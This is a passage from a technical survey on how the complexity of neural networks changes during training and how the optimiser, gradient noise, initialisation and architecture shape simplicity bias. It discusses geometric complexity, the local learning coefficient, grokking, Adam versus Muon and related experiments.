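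Kangaslahti and colleagues tested POLCA on a small language model that adds three-digit numbers. Clustering the ordinary loss curves separated the examples by the position of the digit to predict. Clustering the POLCA curves also identified the examples that require carrying a digit, which the ordinary curves had not revealed. The method also found interpretable groups in English text.

They date each breakthrough to the step at which a curve accelerates most. Even a gentle curve has such a step, so the date alone doesn't prove that anything sudden happened. The better evidence is that the groups correspond to recognisable skills. Finding separate skills also doesn't show that a model learns the simpler ones first, because that requires an independent measure of each skill's complexity.

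### Simple patterns or common ones

*Position* suggests that networks just learn common patterns first. The n-gram theorem shows why this is hard to rule out for text. Adding a word to a pattern can't make it more common. For example, the probability that the first word is "pear" and the third is "apple" can't exceed the probability that the first word is "pear". A model that learned patterns from most to least common would therefore tend to learn unigrams before bigrams and bigrams before 3-grams.

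The two explanations can predict different orders of learning for individual patterns. The phrase "of the" is far more common than the word "walrus". If only frequency matters, a model should learn that "the" often follows "of" before it learns how rare "walrus" is. If the order of the statistic matters more, the model could learn the frequency of "walrus" first, because that statistic involves one word rather than two. Curves averaged over all words, like those for Pythia, can't distinguish these cases.

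Artificial data can separate the effect of a pattern's complexity from the effect of its frequency. In Bardone and colleagues' dataset, the covariance pattern and the fourth-order pattern are equally common, yet a single neuron provably needs far fewer examples to learn the covariance pattern. Quirke and Belrose's edited images also suggest that complexity itself slows learning, since networks were slow to use the high-order clue even though it was present throughout the training data.

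Rende and colleagues' result on synthetic sequences also fits, since the same four-token interactions generated every sequence and the model still learned pairs first. This evidence is weaker because the experiment wasn't designed to separate the two explanations and didn't equalise the strength of the pairwise and four-way patterns.

These results suggest that commonness alone doesn't set the order, though Basri and colleagues' results on unevenly spread data showed that it has an effect of its own. None of these experiments used natural text, so they don't show how much each factor contributes to the order in which language models learn n-grams.

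## Measuring the complexity of the whole network over a training run

Most of the experiments described so far compare a network with a simpler model at successive checkpoints. Another approach is to compute one number for the complexity of the network itself and plot it over the whole training run. Many of these curves rise at first, as they would if training only added complexity, but several fall later, sometimes just as the network gets better at its task. One well-known measure hardly changes during training.

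### Sensitivity to the input

A simple function should change little when its input changes a little. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022), in *Why neural networks find simple solutions*, turn this idea into a measure called geometric complexity. Let $f$ be the network's logits, which are its outputs before the last step converts them to probabilities. For $n$ training examples, the geometric complexity is

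$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|\nabla_x f(x_i)\|^2$$

Here $\nabla_x f(x_i)$ lists how quickly each logit changes with each input value, and the squared double bars mean the sum of its squared entries. A constant function scores 0. The linear classifier $a_1x_1 + a_2x_2 + b$ scores $a_1^2 + a_2^2$, whatever the data.

The measure takes little compute because it needs only gradients at the training points, and a large batch of examples gives a good approximation. An average over all possible inputs would be intractable for a large network, as *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026) points out. However, a network can score low even if its function is very steep where there are no data.

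Dherin and colleagues trained a large ReLU network on ten points from a parabola. The network started close to the zero function, so its geometric complexity was near zero, and its function gradually became more complex as it fitted the points. Other standard initializations also gave values near zero, especially in deep networks. A network that starts out nearly constant has to become steeper to fit anything, so the early rise is expected. More interestingly, the curve through the ten points seemed to stay about as short as possible for the training error reached at each stage. The length of a curve is the integral of $\sqrt{1+f'(x)^2}$, which is roughly $1 + f'(x)^2/2$ for gentle slopes, so short curves have low average squared slope.

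Small differences in how complexity is defined can reverse the result. An earlier measure, which Novak and others studied in 2018, uses the sensitivity of the final probabilities on test data instead of the logits on training data. Suppose a network with one logit doubles all its outputs, so that the logit for one example goes from 2 to 4. No predicted label changes, but the squared slope of the logit quadruples. The probability rises from 0.88 to 0.98, where it responds much less to changes in the logit, and its squared slope falls to about a ninth. A network that becomes more confident late in training can therefore become more complex by one measure and simpler by the other.

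Noisy labels produce a similar disagreement. Arpit and colleagues found that more data points lie close to a decision boundary when networks train on noise. Dherin and colleagues found that the geometric complexity of a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 fell as the share of noisy labels rose. Geometric complexity may fall because confident outputs produce a large loss when the label is wrong, which would keep the logits small.

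Geometric complexity tracks test performance better than the number of weights does. As Dherin and colleagues made a ResNet18 wider, its test loss fell, rose and fell again, which is known as double descent. Geometric complexity followed a similar pattern, while the number of weights only increased.

### Linear regions

A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and computes a linear function in each one. The boundaries between regions are where a hidden unit switches between zero and positive output. With more regions, the function can bend in more places, and the maximum number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so the number of regions seems like a natural measure of complexity.

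Counting every region in a 784-dimensional input space is infeasible, so researchers move along a straight line through the space and count how often any unit switches on or off. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) did this along lines through the origin and a randomly chosen digit, for a network with three layers of 32 units trained on MNIST with varying shares of corrupted labels. The number of regions, averaged over 100 lines and 40 training runs, stayed close to the number of units, 96, throughout training. Networks that had memorised more corrupted labels had slightly more regions, but far from exponentially more.

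*The Evolution of the Interplay Between Input Distributions and Linear Regions* (2023) obtained very similar results for three network sizes over 100 epochs. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) examined a plane instead of a line, using a network with three layers of 64 units. The regions grew early in training and then shrank, so the number of regions on the plane must have fallen and then risen. That number was on the order of $192^2$, or about 37,000, as expected from the network's 192 units.

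The number of kinks is therefore a poor measure of what the network has learned. Every kink counts the same, whether the slope changes from 1 to 1.001 or from 1 to −1, and a network with 96 tiny kinks along a line is almost linear there. The result also doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues' account, in which a ReLU network gains kinks one after another, because their networks start from very small weights. The units' weights then become nearly proportional to one another, so many units switch at the same place. With ordinary initial weights, the units already switch at different places before training begins.

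### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient describes the loss around the current weights, whereas sensitivity and region counts describe the function the network computes. The coefficient is low if there are many ways to change the weights slightly without raising the loss, which suggests that the network isn't using all of its weights.

Suppose that the weights $w^*$ are at a local minimum of the loss, and let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than $\epsilon$. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, the volume follows

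$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,(\log 1/\epsilon)^{m-1}$$

where $c$ is a constant and $m$ is a whole number, often 1. The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. When $m = 1$, halving the tolerance $\epsilon$ divides the volume by $2^\lambda$, so it takes $\lambda$ more bits to specify a point in the smaller set.

If the loss is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the weights with loss below $\epsilon$ form a disc of area $\pi\epsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$. Each weight that affects the loss quadratically adds ½ to $\lambda$, however steep the curvature. A weight that affects the loss only through its fourth power adds ¼, and an unused weight adds nothing.

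The small linear network with loss $\tfrac12(1-uv)^2$ has two weights, but at a solution, increasing $u$ and decreasing $v$ so that $uv$ stays at 1 leaves the output unchanged. The weight settings with loss below $\epsilon$ form a strip along the curve $uv = 1$, with a width proportional to $\sqrt\epsilon$. The network's $\lambda$ is therefore ½, the same as for a network with a single weight.

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, developed an estimator that works for large networks:

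$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[L(w)] - L(w^*)\big), \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{\log n}$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and $L$ the training loss. The average is over random weights near $w^*$, drawn with probability proportional to

$$\exp\!\Big(-n\beta L(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\|w-w^*\|^2\Big)$$

This favours weights with low loss, and $\gamma$ keeps them close to $w^*$. To draw such weights, a program starts at $w^*$ and repeatedly takes a small gradient step on a random batch, adds Gaussian noise, and pulls the weights slightly back towards $w^*$. If the noise barely raises the loss, the estimate is low.

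The quadratic case shows why the formula works. If a weight has curvature $h$ and the pull towards $w^*$ is negligible, its random values have variance $1/(n\beta h)$. This raises the average loss by $\tfrac12 h \times 1/(n\beta h) = 1/(2n\beta)$, which doesn't depend on $h$. Multiplying by $n\beta$ gives ½ for each weight, the correct value for this case. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, $n\beta$ is about 4,620, so an average rise in loss of 0.01 gives an estimate of about 46.

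Lau and colleagues found that the estimator was accurate on deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights, where the true values are known. The true values aren't known for networks like ResNet18, so the estimates there are useful mainly for comparing similar networks. The definition also applies only at a local minimum, and a network in the middle of training usually isn't at one. In practice, the estimates look stable throughout training if the pull towards $w^*$ is strong enough, but no theory explains why.

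### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked the coefficient in two models. One is a language model with two attention layers and about 3 million weights. The other has about 50,000 weights and learns linear regression from examples in its input. Each of its input sequences contains pairs $(x, y)$ that follow a hidden linear rule, plus noise. The rule changes from sequence to sequence, so the model must infer it from the pairs to predict the next $y$.

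They divided training into stages at the points where the coefficient's curve was flat, then looked for changes in the model during each stage.

| Model | Training steps | Coefficient | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | Rises | Learns bigram statistics |
| Language | 900–6,500 | Rises | Begins to use word positions; learns common 3-grams and 4-grams |
| Language | 6,500–8,500 | Falls | Heads that attend to the previous token develop |
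| Language | 8,500–17,000 | Rises | Induction heads form |
| Regression | 0–1,000 | Rises | Learns the best prediction that ignores the earlier examples |
| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | Rises | Learns to infer the rule from the examples |
| Regression | 40,000–320,000 | Falls, over two stages | Improves on typical sequences; gets worse on unusually large inputs |

They found no significant changes in the last stage of either model. The early stages match the order that Belrose and colleagues, among others, found in larger language models. The regression model's first stage resembles the optimal constant solution, since the average rule predicts zero for every input.

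The falls in the coefficient are harder to reconcile with growing complexity. In the regression model, the coefficient fell for most of the training run while the model kept improving on typical sequences. During this time, many weights in its normalisation layers, which rescale the values inside the model, went to zero. Its predictions then depended on only a few internal dimensions, so many other weights no longer had much effect. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this explains part of the fall. They have no clear explanation for the language model, but suggest that interactions between attention heads may play a role.

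Saddle-to-saddle dynamics doesn't account for these falls, since its standard case is the growing rank of a linear network. The theory behind the coefficient does leave room for them. In Bayesian statistics, which weighs every setting of the weights by how well it explains the data, the solution that dominates is roughly the one with the lowest value of

$$nL + \lambda\log n$$

If a complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one but a $\lambda$ 100 higher, Bayesian inference favours the simple one until there are about 117,000 examples, and the complex one after that. When two solutions have the same loss, it always favours the one with the lower $\lambda$, so complexity can also fall. But SGD isn't Bayesian inference, and Hoogland and colleagues describe a full explanation of the stages in which $\lambda$ falls as an open problem.

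The sequence of stages was similar in five runs with different random starts. In the regression model, a measure of curvature detected only one of the four boundaries between stages, so the coefficient provides information that curvature doesn't. The evidence shows only that changes in the coefficient coincide with changes in the model, not that either causes the other.

The method is also slow and sensitive to its settings. Estimating the coefficient at every checkpoint of the small language model took about 200 hours on one graphics processor, though later runs with less sampling needed much less computing time. If the sampling steps are too large, the estimates diverge, and if the pull towards $w^*$ is too weak, the samples move away to a better solution. To keep the sampling stable, Hoogland and colleagues also based $n\beta$ on the batch size instead of the number of training examples,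 so the shape of their curves is more informative than the values.

### Description length and grokking

Compressing a network gives an upper bound on its complexity, measured as description length, but not a lower bound. The Kolmogorov complexity of a file is the length of the shortest program that prints it. No program can compute this length for every file, but a compressed file together with its decompressor is a program that prints the original, so the shortest program can be no longer than the two combined.

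Compressing the raw weights measures complexity poorly, because most of their digits are noise from the random start and random batches. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, first remove as much of this noise as they can without changing the training loss by more than a set amount. They round the weights to a coarse grid and replace each weight matrix with one of lower rank where that saves space. A 128 by 512 matrix has 65,536 entries, for example, but a rank-10 version needs only 6,400 numbers. They search for the combination of rounding and rank that gives the smallest file after compression with bzip2, a standard program. The resulting bounds on complexity are 30 to 40 times tighter than those from the raw weights, whose compressed size barely changes during training.

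They applied the method to grokking, a sudden rise in test accuracy long after the network has fitted its training examples. Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022 for small networks learning modular arithmetic. DeMoss and colleagues used 113 numbers, so each operation had $113^2 = 12{,}769$ possible problems. They trained transformers on 20 per cent of the problems for addition and multiplication, and 30 per cent for subtraction and division.

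A network can answer the training problems correctly either by memorising the answers or by computing the operation. The addition task has about 2,554 training problems. Each answer is one of 113 numbers and takes $\log_2 113 = 6.8$ bits, so a plain list of the answers takes about 17,400 bits. A program for addition modulo 113 is far shorter, and it also solves the 80 per cent of problems left out of training.

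In networks trained with regularisation, the complexity bound rose while the network memorised, then fell as test accuracy climbed. Without regularisation, the bound typically stayed high and the network never generalised. The rise and fall also appeared with different limits on how much the loss could vary during compression.

Measured by description length, the network finds a complex solution first and a simple one later, which reverses the usual order of learning. Once the network has memorised the answers, the training loss does little to push it towards a shorter solution. In these experiments, the pressure to simplify comes largely from regularisation. DeMoss and colleagues trained the networks using AdamW with strong weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step. In some runs, they also added noise to the weights and penalised high effective rank, so part of the fall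 in complexity in those runs is built into the training. The results therefore don't show that plain SGD would simplify a network after it has memorised the data.

The measured complexity depends on the compression method. When the team compressed the weights by rounding alone, they missed the rise and fall in complexity in the networks trained with weight decay on addition and subtraction. A fall in the upper bound could also mean that the weights have become easier for this method to compress, while their shortest possible description has changed less.

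Theory links a short description to good performance on new data. With high probability, the test error exceeds the training error by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{K + 2\log K + \log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $K$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the network and $\delta$ the chance that the bound fails. For 2,554 examples, this is below 1 only if $K$ is less than about 5,000 bits. None of the networks compressed that far, so although the bound moved in the right direction, it guaranteed nothing about any of them. DeMoss and colleagues put this down to the large number of weights and the small dataset.

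*Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) compares complexity measures on the same kind of task. Its proxies for geometric and algorithmic complexity dropped together when the network generalised, so the drop is less likely to be an artefact of one compression method. The paper explains the sudden change with a simplified model that trades off fit against complexity, but it presents the application to transformers as a hypothesis, not a proof about SGD.

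### Whether hidden layers discard information

An older claim about falling complexity concerns how much information a hidden layer holds about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued in 2017 that training has two phases. In a short fitting phase, the hidden layers gain information about both the input and the label. Then, in a much longer compression phase, they lose information about the input while keeping what they need to predict the label. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this compression to the randomness of SGD and thought it helped explain why networks generalise.

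Saxe and others replied in 2018 that the compression came mostly from the activation function and the way of measuring information. A hidden layer without added noise is a fixed function of the input. If every training example produces a slightly different output, the output identifies the example, and the information never changes. To see it change during training, researchers have to limit the precision of the outputs, either by adding noise or by sorting them into bins.

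A single hidden unit shows how the bins can produce compression. Suppose the input $x$ is spread evenly between −1 and 1. The unit multiplies $x$ by a weight $w$ and applies an activation function, and we then sort the result into bins of width 1/15. The table shows how many bits of information the bin carries about the input.

| Weight $w$ | tanh unit | ReLU unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
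| 1 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 6.3 |

As the weight grows, the tanh unit's outputs first spread over more bins, then nearly all collect in the two end bins, close to −1 and 1. The ReLU unit has no upper limit, so its positive outputs keep spreading. Since weights tend to grow during training, a tanh network can seem to compress its input even if it has discarded no information.

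Saxe and others found that ReLU networks generally showed no compression phase, and that compression and generalisation could each occur without the other. They also saw compression in tanh networks trained on the whole training set at once, so SGD's random batches aren't necessary for it. These results show that a fall in binned information can't be a general explanation of why networks generalise. Such a fall is also poor evidence that networks discard irrelevant information, although they may still do so.

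### Why a network might need extra complexity for a while

Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026) ask in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* whether a temporary rise in complexity could be useful. They measure the effective width of a hidden layer, which is roughly the number of distinct functions needed to approximate the outputs of all its units to a given precision. A layer of 100 nearly identical units has an effective width of 1.

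Their main example is a parity over $k$ of $D$ input values. About $k$ hidden units are enough to compute it, but training can only start if some hidden unit receives a gradient that depends on which $k$ inputs the parity uses. If the hidden units compute too few different functions, the gradients for several possible parities are too weak to distinguish from noise.

Singh and colleagues analyse an idealised learner that sees each gradient only up to an error $\tau$. They prove that the required effective width is of order $D^{k-1}\tau^2$, apart from logarithmic factors, if the measure ignores the signs of the weights. Averaging over $N$ fresh examples reduces $\tau^2$ to about $1/N$, so width $R$ and the number of examples trade off as

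$$N R \approx D^{k-1}$$

With $D = 100$ and $k = 3$, the product of effective width and number of examples is about 10,000, ignoring constants. A layer with effective width 100 would need about 100 examples, and one with effective width 10 about 1,000. If the width stays constant as $D$ grows, the number of examples scales as $D^{k-1}$, which matches the number of SGD steps that Abbe and colleagues conjecture for an isolated parity.

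The theorem concerns the width at the start of training. Singh and colleagues tested the idea over whole training runs by estimating the effective width at every step for parities of three values, with $D$ between 5 and 11. The curves depended strongly on the scale of the initial weights. Some successful networks had a temporary peak in complexity, but those that started from small weights showed little or none. The effective width summed over all training steps was more consistent and grew roughly as $D^2$, as predicted. A network can therefore find the solution either through a temporary peak or by keeping its effective width low and training for longer.

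For $D = 10$, networks with a higher effective width fitted the training examples faster, but above a certain effective width they took longer to do well on new examples. Singh and colleagues suggest that the output layer fits the training examples so quickly that little error is left to drive changes in the hidden layer. This could help explain delayed generalisation, though they haven't tested the mechanism directly.

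The experiments are small because effective width is hard to compute. Singh and colleagues write each unit's output as a sum of products of input values, and 11 inputs give 2,048 such products. Even this calculation gives only an upper bound on effective width. The method also requires a known input distribution, so nobody can yet apply it to photographs or text.

### Rising and falling curves compared

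The curves for effective width, geometric complexity and the local learning coefficient all depend on how the network is initialized and trained. The table lists the usual shape of each curve and the conditions under which the measure falls.

| Measure | Typical curve | Case where it falls |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric complexity (slope of the logits) | Starts near zero and rises as the network fits the data | None reported in the ten-point experiment |
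| Sensitivity of the probabilities | Depends on both the slope of the logits and the network's confidence | Can fall as the network becomes more confident |
| Linear regions | Nearly constant along a line, close to the number of units | Early in training, in a flat slice through a network trained on MNIST |
| Local learning coefficient | Rises in most stages | While previous-token heads develop in a language model; late in training in a regression transformer |
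| Description length of the weights | Rises while the network memorises | When a regularised network generalises on modular arithmetic |
| Binned information about the input | Rises early; ReLU networks generally show no later fall | When tanh units saturate |
| Effective width | Varies with the scale of the initial weights | After a temporary peak in some networks that learn parities |

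## How much is due to SGD: optimiser, noise, initialisation and architecture

Researchers often attribute simplicity bias to SGD, and *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), a short survey, describes a common belief that gradient-based training itself favours solutions that generalise. Training a network by SGD involves random batches, a rule for turning gradients into steps, starting weights and an architecture, each of which could contribute to the bias. Changing them one at a time has different effects on the order of learning and on the final solution.

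### Random batches

Networks can learn simple functions first even when they are trained without random batches. Hu and colleagues proved that the early linear phase occurs under gradient descent on the whole training set, and Rahaman and colleagues found that networks learn low frequencies first in full-batch training. Random batches affect the final solution more than the order of learning.

SGD differs from a perfectly smooth descent of the average loss $L$ because it takes steps of finite size and estimates each gradient from a batch. As Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning the identity*, SGD approximately descends a modified loss, which adds to $L$ the terms

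$$\frac{\eta}{4}\|\nabla L\|^2 + \frac{\eta}{4B}\,\mathbb{E}\|\nabla \ell - \nabla L\|^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $B$ the number of examples in a batch and $\ell$ the loss on one example. The term with $\|\nabla L\|^2$ is larger where the loss is steep, and full-batch training has it too. The other term comes from the random batches. It is larger where the gradients of individual examples disagree, and it grows as batches shrink.

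Researchers can also add such a penalty by hand. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) cites work by Geiping and others in which full-batch training with an explicit penalty on the size of the gradient performed as well as SGD. Networks can therefore reach good test accuracy without random batches.

In *Stochastic Collapse*, Chen and colleagues also show how noise can simplify a network by reducing the number of distinct hidden units. Zhang and colleagues' account of saddles relied on the fact that units with zero weights stay at zero and identical units stay identical. Chen and colleagues add that noise can draw a network towards these states.

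This is possible because the noise shrinks as the weights approach such a state. Suppose each step multiplies a small weight by 1.6 or 0.6, with equal probability. The factors average 1.1, so the expected weight grows. But one step of each kind multiplies the weight by $1.6 \times 0.6 = 0.96$, so in most long runs the weight shrinks towards zero.

For a single weight $\theta$, zero attracts SGD if

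$$L''(0) + \tfrac12 D''(0) > 0$$

where $L''(0)$ is the curvature of the loss at zero and $D$ is the strength of the noise, which is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. The curvature is negative at a peak of the loss, but enough noise can still make the sum positive. SGD can then settle at a point that plain gradient descent would leave.

By the same calculation, a two-layer linear network trained with noise of amplitude $\zeta$ never learns a mode whose strength in the data is below $\eta\zeta^2/2$. If $\eta = 0.1$ and $\zeta^2 = 10$, this cut-off is 0.5. Lowering $\eta$ to 0.01 reduces it to 0.05, so a mode of strength 0.3 can then grow, but slowly, because its weights are already very close to zero. Weak modes contain relatively more noise from the training labels, so leaving them out can improve predictions on new data.

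Chen and colleagues looked for this effect in VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 and in an 18-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-100. After training, many layers contained large groups of units with nearly identical weights, and higher learning rates usually left fewer distinct units. The team also varied how long they kept the learning rate high before lowering it. Training loss and test accuracy had levelled off after 10,000 steps, but staying at the high rate for longer still reduced the number of distinct units and improved final test accuracy.

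This fits the theory, but it doesn't show that the loss of distinct units caused the improvement. The theory also predicts that smaller batches act like higher learning rates, but changing the batch size had no such regular effect on the number of distinct units.

Noise doesn't always favour the simplest weights. Arditi and colleagues trained a linear network with two residual layers to output its own input, using noisy labels. Setting all the weights to zero solves the task, because each layer then passes its input on unchanged, but so does any pair of layers that undo each other. SGD generally reached a solution with nonzero weights, which depended on the label noise. If the noise has 16 times the variance in one coordinate as in another, the first layer stretches the noisier coordinate twice as much, and the second layer reverses this. When they wrote each weight matrix as a product of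 two matrices, the weights did shrink to zero. Both versions of the network can compute the same functions, so the effect of noise depends on how the architecture represents them.

The noise may also disappear if a network can fit every example exactly, because every example's gradient, and so every batch's, is then zero at the solution. Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025), in *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, compared a small convolutional network that could not fit all of CIFAR-10 with a wider one that could. At any fixed learning rate, noise kept the small network's loss above its minimum. At low learning rates, the wide network converged to a minimum and the effective noise decayed towards zero. This suggests that gradient noise affects large networks mainly at high learning rates, or before they have fitted the data.

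### Adam and the second feature

Plain gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient, so weights with small gradients move almost as fast as those with large ones. If two weights have gradients of 1 and 0.01, gradient descent moves the first weight 100 times as far as the second. An extreme version of Adam, called signGD, uses only the sign of each gradient and moves both equally far.

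Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues worked out the consequences for a two-layer ReLU network in *The Rich and the Simple* (2025). In their data, one class forms a cluster on the left of a plane, and the other forms two clusters on the right, one high and one low. A vertical line separates the classes fairly well, but the best boundary bends around the left-hand cluster.

Gradient descent provably turns every hidden unit towards the horizontal direction, which gives a straight boundary. With signGD, the units that favour the right-hand class split between two diagonal directions, and the boundary becomes V-shaped. Gradient descent therefore finds the simpler solution, where simplicity is measured by agreement with a linear classifier. The proof assumes unlimited data, fixed output weights and a simplified loss. Experiments with ordinary Adam and 5,000 examples gave boundaries similar to those in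 the proof, but Adam's test accuracy was only 0.32 percentage points higher than gradient descent's.

The difference was larger when the training data contained a misleading clue. In one experiment, training images of the digit 0 had a red patch and those of 1s and 2s had a green patch, and the researchers swapped the colours in the test images. In another, each image had a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or truck. The digit matched the label 95 per cent of the time and the photograph always did. "Worst group" in the table means the combination of digit and vehicle on which the network was least accurate.

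| Test | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured patch: test accuracy, colours swapped | 66.6% | 86% |
| Coloured patch: agreement with a linear model | 95.5% | 84% |
| Digit and vehicle: accuracy in the worst group | 0.81% | 14.17% |
| Digit and vehicle: the same, after retraining the last layer on balanced data | 71.04% | 84.66% |

The last two rows show that the SGD-trained network had learned a lot about vehicles, although its answers hardly reflected this. The high agreement with the linear model in the patch test is probably partly due to both models relying on the patch. Vasudeva and colleagues also found higher worst-group accuracy with Adam on four other benchmarks, two using images and two using text. They note that simplicity bias can help when test data come from the same source as the training data, and they don't conclude that Adam is always better.

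Networks trained with Adam can still learn simple functions first. Rahaman and colleagues used Adam when they found that networks learn low frequencies first, and Bardone and colleagues used it when they found that their U-Net relied on means and covariances before higher-order statistics. Adam can therefore weaken the preference for a linear solution without removing other orderings.

### Muon and the loss of gradual growth

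Muon is a newer optimiser that has become popular because it trains quickly. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) lists DeepSeek-V4 among the language models trained with it. Muon adjusts each layer's update matrix so that all its singular values are about equal.

In the two-layer linear network described earlier, gradient descent learns the strongest mode first, so the rank of the solution rises step by step. An idealised Muon, with exact equalisation and no momentum, increases every mode's weight in both layers at the same constant rate. The learned strength is the product of the two weights, so with a suitable unit of time it grows as

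$$a(t) = t^2 \quad\text{until it reaches } s, \text{ at } t = \sqrt{s}$$

Modes of strength 4 and 1 both start growing immediately. The weak mode finishes at $t = 1$ and the strong one at $t = 2$, the reverse of their order under gradient descent. The network skips the stage at which it computes only the strong mode, and its rank no longer rises gradually. Dragutinović and colleagues credit earlier work with this result. They add a similar one for linear self-attention, where gradient descent learns one attention head at a time and idealised Muon learns all of them together.

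They then tested how this difference affects a network's reliance on a misleading clue. They added one bright pixel to every MNIST training image and set its position according to the digit. A convolutional network could use either the digit's shape or the pixel to classify these images. The test sets included digits without the pixel and digits with the pixel in the position assigned to a different digit.

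The network relied on the digit alone for much longer with SGD than with Muon, and the pixel had more influence on its final answers with Muon. SGD reached higher peak accuracy than Muon on ordinary digits when the pixel was faint, but lower when it was bright. The researchers attribute this to SGD learning the stronger feature first. Learning in sequence helps when the pixel is faint, because the digit is then the stronger feature. A bright pixel is stronger than the digit, so SGD concentrates on it, while Muon learns the digit as well.

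This explains why the result doesn't contradict Vasudeva and colleagues, whose coloured patch was a strong clue. It also shows that "simple" needs a definition. A rule that reads the position of one pixel has a much shorter description than a digit recogniser, yet SGD used the digit first when the pixel was faint. The order followed the features' strength in the data, not their description length. But the comparison uses each network's peak accuracy on clean digits, and someone who had only the misleading training data wouldn't know when to stop training.

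Two further tasks suggest that learning in sequence can help a network find structure that several problems share. In the first, a linear network translates between seven input formats and seven output formats for the same four items. Training covers 14 of the 49 combinations. SGD and idealised Muon both fit these perfectly, but only SGD's solution works for the other 35. Its shared layer has a rank of about 4, the number of items, while idealised Muon's has a much higher effective rank.

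In the second task, a small transformer continues sequences that go round a cycle of eight numbers in equal jumps. It trains on jumps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. With SGD, it predicts sequences with the unseen jump of −2 almost as well as those with jumps of 2, but with Muon it does poorly on −2. Presenting the training data in a planned order didn't fix this, but controlling the order in which the network learned its weights did help. This is more direct evidence than the optimiser comparison that sequential learning matters.

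These tasks are small, and Dragutinović and colleagues chose them for their hidden common structure. It is unclear whether the same results hold in large language models, where a direct comparison is difficult because SGD is often unstable at that scale.

### The starting weights

The scale of the initial weights affects both the order in which a network learns and the function it ends up with. Small weights can produce saddle-to-saddle dynamics, in which the function grows more complex in steps. Large weights lead towards lazy training, in which the weights change little, and can leave high-frequency fluctuations in the final function.

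Das and colleagues found that test accuracy on CIFAR-10 can depend strongly on the initial scale. They also varied the training method. The table gives the difference in test accuracy, in percentage points, between the best and worst initial scales.

| Training method | Gap, batches of 16 | Gap, batches of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, learning rate 0.001 | 22.8 | 26.5 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01 | 9.7 | 23.8 |
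| SGD, learning rate 0.1 | 4.5 | 8.1 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01, with a penalty on large weights | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | 1.6 | 4.3 |

Extending the low-rate training from 300 to 5,000 epochs hardly changed the gap. Das and colleagues propose that, for plain SGD, the influence of the starting weights fades with

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_k \eta_k^2$$

where $\eta_k$ is the learning rate at step $k$. Training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 multiplies this sum by about 17, but a tenfold higher learning rate multiplies it by 100. Smaller batches increase it too, because they put a smaller number under the fraction and give more steps per epoch. The gap at different batch sizes shrinks at roughly the rates that this sum predicts.

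A deliberately bad initialisation can lower test accuracy even further. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, made several copies of each training image, blanked out random pixels in each copy, and gave every copy a random label. They trained a network until it had memorised these labels, then continued training it on the original images with the correct labels. The table shows test accuracy for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. Training accuracy was at least 99.99 per cent in every case.

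| Method used with the correct labels | Random start | Bad start |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With random crops and flips of the images | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With a penalty on large weights | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With all three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

When plain SGD started from weights trained on random labels, it found a solution close by. The weights moved a distance of only about a fifth of their final size, compared with 95 per cent from a random start. In a two-dimensional example, training on random labels produced an extremely jagged decision boundary, which stayed unnaturally complex after training on the correct labels.

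So any tendency of plain SGD towards simple functions was too weak to undo an existing complex one. Liu and colleagues conclude that explicit regularisation matters much more for generalisation than researchers had assumed. Their conclusion is reasonable for bad starts, but from an ordinary random start plain SGD still reached 84.8 per cent without explicit regularisation. It is surprising that momentum helps, since it doesn't penalise complexity directly. It may work by making the steps larger. With the usual setting of 0.9, steps that keep going in one direction grow to ten times their original size. Larger steps also reduced the influence of the starting weights in Das and colleagues' experiments.

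### What random weights compute

The rival explanation is that the bias towards simple functions comes from the architecture. The parameter-function map takes each setting of the weights to the function the network computes with those weights. Some functions come from far more settings than others, so random weights produce them far more often. If these common functions are simple, even a training method with no bias of its own will usually find a simple function that fits the data.

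Madhow and Wang's *Deep lifts* (2026) credits earlier work, including Valle-Pérez et al. (2019), with early evidence that uniformly random weights produce some functions far more often than others. Mingard et al. (2021) analysed SGD as approximate Bayesian sampling, in which the chance of ending at a function depends on how many weight settings produce it. Chiang et al. (2023) used networks found without gradients to argue that the loss landscape can explain generalisation without any bias from gradient descent.

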